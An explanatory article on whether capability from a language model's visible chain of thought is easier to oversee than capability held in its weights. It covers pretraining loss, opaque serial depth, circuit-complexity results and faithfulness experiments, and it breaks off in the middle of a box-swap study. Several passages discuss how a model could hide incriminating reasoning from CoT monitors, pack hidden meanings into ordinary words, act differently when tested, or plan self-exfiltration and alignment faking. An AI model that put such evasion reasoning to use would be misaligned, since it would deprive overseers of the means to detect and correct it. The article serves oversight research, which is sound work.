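# Is Capability from Visible Reasoning Easier to Oversee than Capability in a Model's Weights?

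## Two sources of a language model's capability

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use these models to build chat assistants and, increasingly, agents, which use tools, run code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model can get better at hard tasks in two ways. It can write out more reasoning before it answers, in words that a person or another program can read. It can also learn more during training, so that it needs to write less and does more of the work internally. Most current systems combine the two, in proportions that have changed between generations.

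Those proportions matter for safety. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, noted in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. Someone therefore has to keep track of what agents do and work out what happened when one misbehaves. How well they can do this depends partly on where the model's ability comes from.

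### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists up through a stack of layers, each of which combines information from the tokens so far. The top layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

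The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. A large model has billions of them. Training sets their values, which stay fixed while the model answers. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Whatever helps prediction, including facts and rules of grammar, ends up in the weights without anyone entering it by hand, and people cannot simply read it off. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as building a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and argues that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates.

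A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its answers and actions. Researchers first obtained it by prompting models to think out loud, which made the models more capable. Developers then began to train for it, producing reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without being prompted. The main training method is outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the final results but not the reasoning, and training makes the kind of text that led to good results more likely.

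Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training which rewards only the final answer treats the chain of thought much like the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that flow between layers. Such training shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. This matters for oversight because the reasoning may contain things that training would have penalised in the answer, including an intent to misbehave. When an older model reasons only because a prompt asks it to, its reasoning has been under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes, so Korbak and colleagues regard it as less trustworthy.

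Developers can also vary how much reasoning a finished model writes, through a setting usually called reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* gives test results for those two models at the "high" setting. The choice became partly automatic with GPT-5, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented as a single system that selects between a quick response and longer thinking. The visible reasoning behind a single product's answers can therefore range from almost none to several pages.

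### One problem, worked two ways

The following word problem takes three steps to solve. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 40 of the rolls and divides the rest equally among 4 shelters. How many rolls does each shelter get?

A model that answers at once takes in the question and outputs "8". Any arithmetic happens inside its layers, and it may not be a multiplication, a subtraction and a division in that order. The weights may contain a shortcut, or pretraining may have included a nearly identical problem with its solution. An overseer sees only the question and the digit, which fit all of these possibilities equally well. If the model had answered 18, someone working through the problem might guess that the model left out the sale, because 72 divided by 4 is 18, but there would be no record of the process to check the guess against.

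A reasoning model would write something like 6 × 12 = 72, then 72 − 40 = 32, then 32 ÷ 4 = 8. Each line takes several forward passes. By the time the model gets to the subtraction, 72 is already in the text, where later passes can read it. The overseer can check each line. If the second line had been 72 − 40 = 42, the overseer could see the mistake and why the final answer was wrong.

Arithmetic is a harmless case, but the difference becomes more serious when the overseer is concerned with conduct. Suppose the model can open files, and one of them holds the answer key. A model that copies "8" from the key gives the same output as a model that calculates it. An overseer could learn from a log of the model's actions that it opened the file, but not whether it used what it found. If the model also wrote out its reasoning, it might mention the key there, or it might copy the answer and write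 three lines of arithmetic above it. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how closely the written reasoning matches what produced the answer, and nothing in the mechanics described so far guarantees it.

### Where OpenAI's gains came from

OpenAI has long described progress in these terms. When it announced GPT-4.5, it wrote of scaling "two complementary paradigms", unsupervised learning (the family of methods that includes pretraining) and reasoning, and called them two axes of intelligence. An ordinary benchmark score reflects both, so outsiders had little way to measure them separately until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published a series of measurements of OpenAI's models taken after pretraining and before any later stage. He published them partly because he hoped developers would agree on shared limits based on them.

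The measure is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explained it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

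log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the correct second token, and N is the number of tokens. Lower scores are better. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

Log-perplexity is useful for separating the sources of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Writing out a chain of thought does not lower it either, according to the summary of Pachocki's post in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A change in log-perplexity is therefore a change in what pretraining put into the weights.

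According to the same summary, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 later began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Kaplan compared losses of this kind with an index of overall capability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the figures for GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives those for o3, the reasoning model that followed. The third column below converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

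| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | not given |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly as GPT-4o | about 40% | 149 |
| Model with the mathematics results | about 0.76 | 47% | not given |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3, in the middle rows, were about equally good at predicting text when pretraining ended, yet GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points in capability. That difference arose after pretraining, and Lorica attributes much of it to reinforcement learning.

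In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz saw little difference in pretraining on Pachocki's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz concluded that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was very large. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Other reasonable fits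 give a ratio between four and ten.

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is one reason to be cautious about the flat part of this curve. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objected that vocabulary size and the choice of test text can shift the figure even between models of identical capacity. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz was concerned that the chart may not correct for this.

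Suppose a test text takes up 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one, which has a larger vocabulary. At a loss of 0.91 per token under the old tokenizer, GPT-4's total loss is 910. A model with a loss of 0.904 per token under the new tokenizer has a total of about 859, which is nearly 6% lower, although the published averages differ by less than 1%. Failing to correct for the change of tokenizer could therefore hide real progress in pretraining, but only at the point of the switch. It would not make progress look flat in the years after GPT-4o, and it would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, which does not involve GPT-4.

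Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries more broadly that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but admits it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The test set also consists of unpublished OpenAI code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

Even if the curve is accurate, it describes only OpenAI. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that it took this shape because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was rather flat, according to a METR analysis reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice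 as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's made a similar turn only in late 2025. The two sources can evidently grow at different times and in a different order at different companies.

Pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but broad capability indexes show no matching jump. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, have suggested an explanation, which Techkoll also reports. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens for some years and mainly in prediction later, overall scores could have climbed steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. It fits the GPT-4o and o1 figures well, but nobody has tested it directly.

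### Why the difference is one of degree

The two sources are less separate in a working model than they look in the historical record. The weights produce every token of a chain of thought. When the reasoning model wrote 72 − 40 = 32, the subtraction happened in the layers, and the text recorded only its result. A stronger model can take larger steps. It might write (72 − 40) ÷ 4 = 8 and skip the rest, or go straight to the answer. Written reasoning therefore always leaves out some of the computation, and how much it leaves out depends on the weights. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links lower perplexity to better reasoning with no written steps, so the recent return of pretraining gains matters somewhat for oversight.

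Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, so the capability behind o1's higher scores than GPT-4o's is in that sense stored there too. Those gains may not all come from longer reasoning, since Kaplan notes that this stage teaches models to write code and to be helpful assistants, among other things. Raschka gives a reasonable approximation in which pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

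Skills can also move from text into weights. When a developer trains a model on solutions written by people or by an earlier model, the weights adjust to predict each line from the lines before it. The new model may then produce in one line a result that the earlier model needed three lines to reach, much as a child who once added six twelves on paper later remembers that the answer is 72. An overseer then has less reasoning to read, even though the ability is the same.

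Researchers can still measure how much one source contributes by holding the other fixed. If the same weights perform better at high reasoning effort than at low, the improvement comes from the additional written reasoning. If a new model outperforms an old one when neither is allowed to reason in writing, the improvement comes from the weights.

### What "easier to oversee" means

Monitorability has a fairly settled meaning. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Overseers want this knowledge at different times, though. An earlier UK AISI report, from May 2026, warned of systems becoming harder to "audit, monitor, and investigate". Auditing corresponds to predicting a model's behaviour before release, monitoring to catching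 misbehaviour as it happens, and investigating to finding out afterwards what went wrong. A model may be easy to oversee at one of these stages and hard to oversee at another.

Real-time detection of misbehaviour is mostly automated, because agents act too quickly and too often for people to read everything. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes the now common practice of having one language model review another's actions, its chain of thought, or both, and block an action before it does harm. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is called a CoT monitor. It can detect a plan before the model acts on it, if the plan appears in the text. When a model acts without first writing out its reasoning, the monitor has only the action to judge.

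Investigation after an incident is less hurried, so people can spend days on a single transcript, run the model again under altered conditions, or examine its activations. Written reasoning gives them a place to start, but it could also mislead them if it is a plausible but unfaithful account of how the model reached its answer. A bare answer doesn't carry this risk because it comes with no such account.

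To predict a model's behaviour before release, testers need to learn what it can do and what it tends to do. Korbak and colleagues observe that reading chains of thought can also alert developers to tests that do not reflect behaviour in real use, which may happen when a model detects that it is being tested. But the capability a model gains from writing out its reasoning rises with reasoning effort, so testers who allow too little effort will underestimate a model that customers later run at the highest setting.

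Pretraining loss gives some advance notice of capability in the weights, and Kaplan considers it good enough to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But that forecast covers only general strength, and it did not show that models would begin to resolve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. After seeing OpenAI's chart, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on the scale, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase.

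## Why long computations have to pass through the text

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down. This limit comes from its architecture and holds whatever the model has learned. Some tasks are therefore too long for a model to complete without leaving some of its working in the text, which helps an overseer.

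### How information moves through the layers

The list of numbers representing the 50th token of a text enters the bottom layer and moves up through the stack. At each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information about tokens 1 to 49, but only as it stood one layer below. Layer 30 at token 50 can therefore use what layer 29 computed at token 12. The model also still has in memory what layer 80 computed at token 12, but at token 50 only layers above the 80th can use it.

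Information can thus move up through the layers, at the same token or a later one, but never down. A result that reaches the top layer can only be used to choose the next token. That token enters at the bottom layer, where the next forward pass can build on it. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones.

Suppose a model works out the baker's 6 × 12 in layer 60, but its weights can do the subtraction only in layer 20. Layer 20 has already run by then, so it can't use the 72 in that pass. If the model writes "72", the number enters the first layer of the next pass and reaches layer 20 in time for the subtraction.

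*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer question gives the model more tokens to process in parallel but does not make the computation deeper, so it does not lift the limit. A different architecture can. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a looped design in which results from late layers get back to early layers without passing through the text.

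### Counting the steps in a 100-layer model

If each layer counts as one step, an ordinary transformer with 100 layers can perform about 100 steps in a row when it answers at once. If it first writes 1,000 tokens, each pass through the layers can start from what the previous pass wrote, so the longest chain of steps is 1,000 × 100 = 100,000. The model can still perform only about 100 steps in a row without writing a token.

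A hundred steps can include far more than a hundred operations, because each layer does many at the same time. For example, a network can add 1,024 numbers in 10 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the 512 results in pairs, and so on. Other calculations do not split up like this. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some large fixed number, and repeating this on the result 1,000 times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, and cryptographers know no general shortcut when the prime factors of the divisor are secret. If each squaring takes one layer, the imaginary model can do 100 of them before it has to write down the current result.

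### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind named this limit opaque serial depth and gave a method for calculating it. It is the length of the longest computation a system can do between one readable point and the next. In the 100-layer example, it is about 100 whether the model writes nothing or 1,000 tokens. The researchers want AI systems that can reason at length but have a low opaque serial depth.

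Layers are a poor unit for comparing real models, since an attention layer does more than a simple one and designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah instead break the network down into elementary operations with at most two inputs and count the longest path through them. A multiplication has a depth of 1, and adding four numbers has a depth of 2. Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

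- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2.
- The second hidden layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. For four of Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives totals from 4,490 (1 billion parameters) to 11,662 (27 billion). These are upper bounds, because a cleverer arrangement of the same calculation might be shallower. Upper bounds are the useful kind for oversight because the model cannot exceed them. A program released by the same team estimates the depth from a model's code in seconds, but its estimates are about 28% higher than the hand calculation.

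More weights do not necessarily mean more depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for this 91-billion-parameter model and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The hypothetical model had only 28 layers, which probably explains much of the difference, but the comparison shows that a developer can add a great deal of stored knowledge without letting the model reason for longer outside the text.

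Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count somewhat differently, treating any function of two 32-bit values as a single step. They get 1,954 for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, less than half of Google DeepMind's figure for the same network, so depths are comparable only within one method. For a standard transformer, their count is approximately

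depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers for each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. If the imaginary 100-layer model has d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, its depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the text length adds 100 and doubling d adds 400, but doubling the number of layers adds another 8,600.

Developers have added layers slowly. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found no open-weight chain-of-thought model that exceeds 17,000 on their measure. They expect depth to double only every three to four years if computing power for training keeps growing fivefold a year and designs stay the same.

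All these figures depend on a judgement about what is readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the depth of a Google model that drafts a whole block of text at once and then revises it over up to 48 rounds. The depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts and the numbers that accompany them count as readable, and roughly 48 times if they don't.

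Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model learned to use it by imitating material that people understand, and if nobody has since changed the design to make it stand for something else. They ignore whether later training has garbled the text, because they want a depth figure that a developer can calculate before training starts. A model can therefore have a low depth even if nobody can follow its chain of thought.

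Under this definition, the readable points include the notes an agent saves for itself and the messages it sends to other agents in ordinary text, so an overseer who reads only the chain of thought may miss some of the reasoning. The definition excludes computers that an agent operates from the AI system. An agent can write a short program that performs a million successive steps and read only the result. The overseer can read the program, but the chain of thought doesn't record each step of the calculation.

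### What theorists have proved

Theorists study the same limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains every problem that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The gates can take any number of inputs, and some can take a majority vote. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside TC⁰. This class includes adding and counting. Theorists believe it excludes following an arbitrary finite-state machine (a device that updates its state by a fixed rule with each symbol it reads) and deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

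Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that writing out steps lets a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem that it probably could not solve otherwise. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how much the number of steps matters. The middle column of the table shows the rough scale, ignoring constant factors.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
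|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic in n | about 10 | At most slightly more, with no concrete example of a problem that benefits |
| Linear in n | about 1,000 | Also following any finite-state machine |
| Quadratic in n | about 1,000,000 | Also the one-way street problem |
| Any polynomial in n | varies | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

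A few words of reasoning therefore add little in theory, and the gain comes when the reasoning grows along with the problem.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer with T written steps can reproduce any circuit of T gates. Each written token records the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, the model uses attention to fetch the gate's two inputs from the question or earlier tokens, then combines them in a few layers. The result is written as a new token, which enters the model at the first layer, so all the layers are available again for the next gate.

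Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine long sequences of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one object out of five. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each step could do the task. Because these models had also seen the intermediate arrangements in training, they trained other models to predict the same arrangements without being able to write them down and build on them. Those models did much worse, so the benefit came from the writing and not from the extra training data.

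The theorems rest on several assumptions. Most of the limits on transformers without written steps matter only if TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open the question of whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. Li and colleagues avoid that assumption for models that calculate with a fixed number of digits. Without written steps, such a model cannot tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. They also establish only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them.

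Length is the bigger difficulty in practice. The theorems fix the number of layers and let the input grow without limit, whereas real models have many layers and finite inputs. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) presents a task that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only by writing, but that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve without writing. The five-object task is similar. A network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the pairs, and finish 1,024 of them in 10 rounds, which would fit comfortably in 100 layers. The theorems alone therefore do not show that a large model must write to solve a particular problem of ordinary length. However, trained models often do much less than their depth would allow. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026)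 found that capable models of up to 14 billion parameters could only guess the result of four or more box swaps when they had to answer immediately.

He and colleagues proved a result that applies to existing models, regardless of how they were trained. They define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach. Replacing a model's chain of thought with filler, or with a copy of the question, reduces its accuracy to the ceiling or below. They also proved that no shallow process can closely imitate the chains of a model that beats the ceiling, so the tokens in those chains must build on one another. When they erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop shows that these models depended on their written reasoning, but not that every transformer would have to, because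 nobody knows the ceiling for those problems.

### Necessity and propensity

For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand what it writes there. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalized reasoning property. The need for working memory follows from the structural limit of the architecture, but the claim that people can understand the text is empirical. Pretraining on human text gives models a strong habit of using words as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that reasoning training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, but they warn that much more reasoning training could change this.

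Models also write out reasoning they could have done internally. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity, where the model cannot do the task without writing, from propensity, where it could but tends to write anyway. Many current models could probably solve the baker problem without writing out any steps, so three lines of arithmetic there would be an example of propensity, while a thousand successive squarings would be a case of necessity.

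The difference between needing to write out reasoning and tending to do so matters most when a model has something to hide. A model that only tends to write may stop, for example because it becomes aware that someone is reading or because its training penalised long chains of thought. If it cannot do the task without writing, it has to write whatever its preferences. This need can still shrink as stronger models take larger steps without writing.

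Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning also affects how much an overseer should conclude from a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it. If the model could have planned the misbehaviour internally, a clean chain is weak evidence that it did not. Monitors have caught models writing in their reasoning that they were about to cheat, but Korbak and colleagues could not tell how many of those models needed to write this down and how many only had a tendency to.

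### What the argument leaves open

The structural argument shows that in a long enough computation, some of the information the model is using must be in the text, but not that a person can read it. The next forward pass needs a token that carries the right content, and the computation works equally well even if the model uses that token differently from how a reader would understand it. He et al. state that their theorems do not require the chain to be faithful or readable.

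The text is a narrow channel. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so one token can carry at most 18 bits of information. Inside the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, each token is represented by 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, so the model cannot simply copy its internal state into the text. Sheffield and colleagues raise the possibility that a narrow channel could lead training to pack hidden meanings into ordinary words, though they are unsure whether this argument is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that transformers could in principle hide computation in text undetectably. Even an accurate token records only part of the computation. For example, the 72 in the baker problem does not show why the model multiplied.

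A further objection is that a model could write down the reasoning it needs without revealing a hidden aim. A bookkeeper who is stealing from her employer may need notes because she cannot hold a month of figures in her head, but they can consist entirely of invoice numbers, amounts and dates, just like an honest bookkeeper's. She will remember that she is stealing without writing it down. Similarly, a model's weights are the same in every forward pass, so if they give rise to a hidden aim, they can do so again at each token without any reminder in the text. Attention can also carry unwritten conclusions to later tokens, as long as they only need to move to higher layers. Korbak and colleagues accept that, even on hard tasks, the written part of the reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

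The notebook hides a theft best when the theft needs the same figures as the honest job. But suppose the bookkeeper also has to predict which payments an auditor will check, and then adjust dozens of entries so that they still balance. These workings may be too long to do in her head, and an honest bookkeeper wouldn't need them. If they are too long, she would have to write them openly, disguise them or invent an innocent reason for them, and each of these would leave something for the auditor to find.

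Sheffield and colleagues think that many of the most serious plots would be like this. To secretly set up a copy of itself on the developer's computers, or to behave well in training so that it can gain power later, a model would seem to need to develop a strategy and revise it repeatedly. Complexity theory gives this some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that shallow circuits cannot solve planning problems in general if widely believed conjectures hold. But a particular plan may be much easier than the general case, and a model that learned a ready-made plan in pretraining would not have to invent one.

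Some harmful acts need little planning. An agent that approves payments could let a fraudulent one through with a single word, and an agent with access to a password could paste it into a public message. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the gravest harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they expect more exceptions as people begin to routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes decisions.

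## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

The architecture forces a model to write out some long computations, but on a given problem the model may not use what it wrote. Researchers test this by cutting, rewording or corrupting the written reasoning and checking whether the model then gives a different answer.

In the baker problem, a researcher could change the first line to 6 × 12 = 76 and let the model continue. A model that works from the text would write 76 − 40 = 36 and then 36 ÷ 4 = 9, so an answer of 9 shows that the written line influenced the result. An answer of 8 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the line or noticed the mistake and redone the multiplication.

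### The 2023 experiments at Anthropic

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran four interventions on a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters:

- Early answering: they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- Adding mistakes: a second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the assistant continued from there.
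- Filler tokens: they replaced the reasoning with dots, to see whether the additional forward passes help on their own.
- Paraphrasing: a model reworded the beginning of the reasoning, to see whether the exact wording carried hidden information.

The experiments used eight multiple-choice tests. The reasoning averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. In one algebra question, 30% of a fictional people called the Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The assistant multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When its reasoning contained 20% instead of 24%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the choices. It then picked 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

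The scores in the table summarise how often the answer changed across all the points where the researchers intervened. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Test | Score, early answering | Score, adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
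| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The assistant's answers depended most on the written reasoning in tests where it did worst without reasoning, and hardly at all in easy school science. This dependence had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other test except AQuA. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no improvement in accuracy over answering without reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. Lanham and colleagues therefore found no sign that this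 assistant used the extra tokens for unwritten computation or encoded hidden information in its phrasing.

They then compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computing time, they measured only how often a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one. On six, it changed its answer more often than any other size, probably because the smaller models could not yet make good use of reasoning. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, the two answers agreed more often as models grew, and more often on easier sums. The researchers concluded that anyone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model than the best available.

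If that conclusion held for all tasks, oversight through written reasoning would get worse with every generation of models.

### A measure that tracks accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models and found a flaw in the simple measure. Some small models favour one letter whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks as if it ignores its reasoning, when in fact it cannot do the task at all. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and counted how often a model kept the same letter:

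normalised score = (share of answers that stay the same with and without reasoning) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

A high score is supposed to indicate unfaithful reasoning. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and picks the same letter after the options are shuffled, so it scores 1 / 1 = 1. A model that knows every answer to a set of four-option questions also gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but the correct option has the same letter after shuffling only a quarter of the time, so it scores 1 / 0.25 = 4.

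The correction removed most of the apparent unfaithfulness of the smallest models. It also revealed a close link between accuracy and the score. Differences in accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected scores, compared with 2.5% before the correction (an R² of 0.025). The two imaginary models suggest that part of this link is built into the formula, because knowing the answers raises the score however the model uses its reasoning. Bentham and colleagues advised against using the measure to assess faithfulness. They argued that if it were valid, models whose written reasoning usually seems plausible would have to reason differently from people on any task they do well.

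Their results still showed some effect of size. In the Llama 2 family, which ranges from 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models depended less on their reasoning by both versions of the measure. But the measure does not show why. Someone who can multiply 6 by 12 both in her head and on paper gets 72 either way, so the matching answers do not show whether she looked at the paper. To find out, a researcher has to write a wrong figure on the paper and know in advance which wrong answer it should lead to.

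### The box-swap study

Xin built such a test in October 2026. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model receives a list of 2 to 24 swaps. It must write down the contents of every box after each swap and then give the final arrangement. In the edited condition, the prompt contains the first few steps of a solution, but the last arrangement in those steps is replaced with a different one. The model then continues from the altered arrangement.

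The following example has four swaps, and the edit comes after the second. Each entry lists the contents of boxes 1 to 4.

| Step | Correct solution | Solution with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 3 | C B A D | C B A D |
| Swap boxes 2 and 4 | C D A B | **B D A C** (edited) |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | D C A B | D B A C |
| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | D A C B | D A B C |

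A model that continues from the edited line will answer D A B C, while one that works out the swaps itself will answer D A C B. The same swaps applied to two different arrangements always give different results, so continuing from an edited line always leads to a wrong answer. Xin sorted the responses by whether they followed the edit, returned to the correct solution, were wrong in some other way or were unusable.

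Xin tested 25 open-weight models on 7,200 items each: ten Qwen3 models, three Gemma 3 models, three Llama 3 models, OLMo 2 at eight stages of its training, and a compressed copy of one Qwen3 model. Five of the ten Qwen3 models had only been pretrained. The table shows the other five, which had also received further training. Its last two columns give accuracy when the model had to answer immediately, where guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

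| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Own steps correct up to the edit position | Follows the edit | Follows it, if its own steps were correct | Answers at once, 2 swaps | Answers at once, 4 or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23% | 18% | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.7 billion | 93% | 85% | 86% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 96% | 91% | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| 8 billion | 89% | 94% | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 4% |

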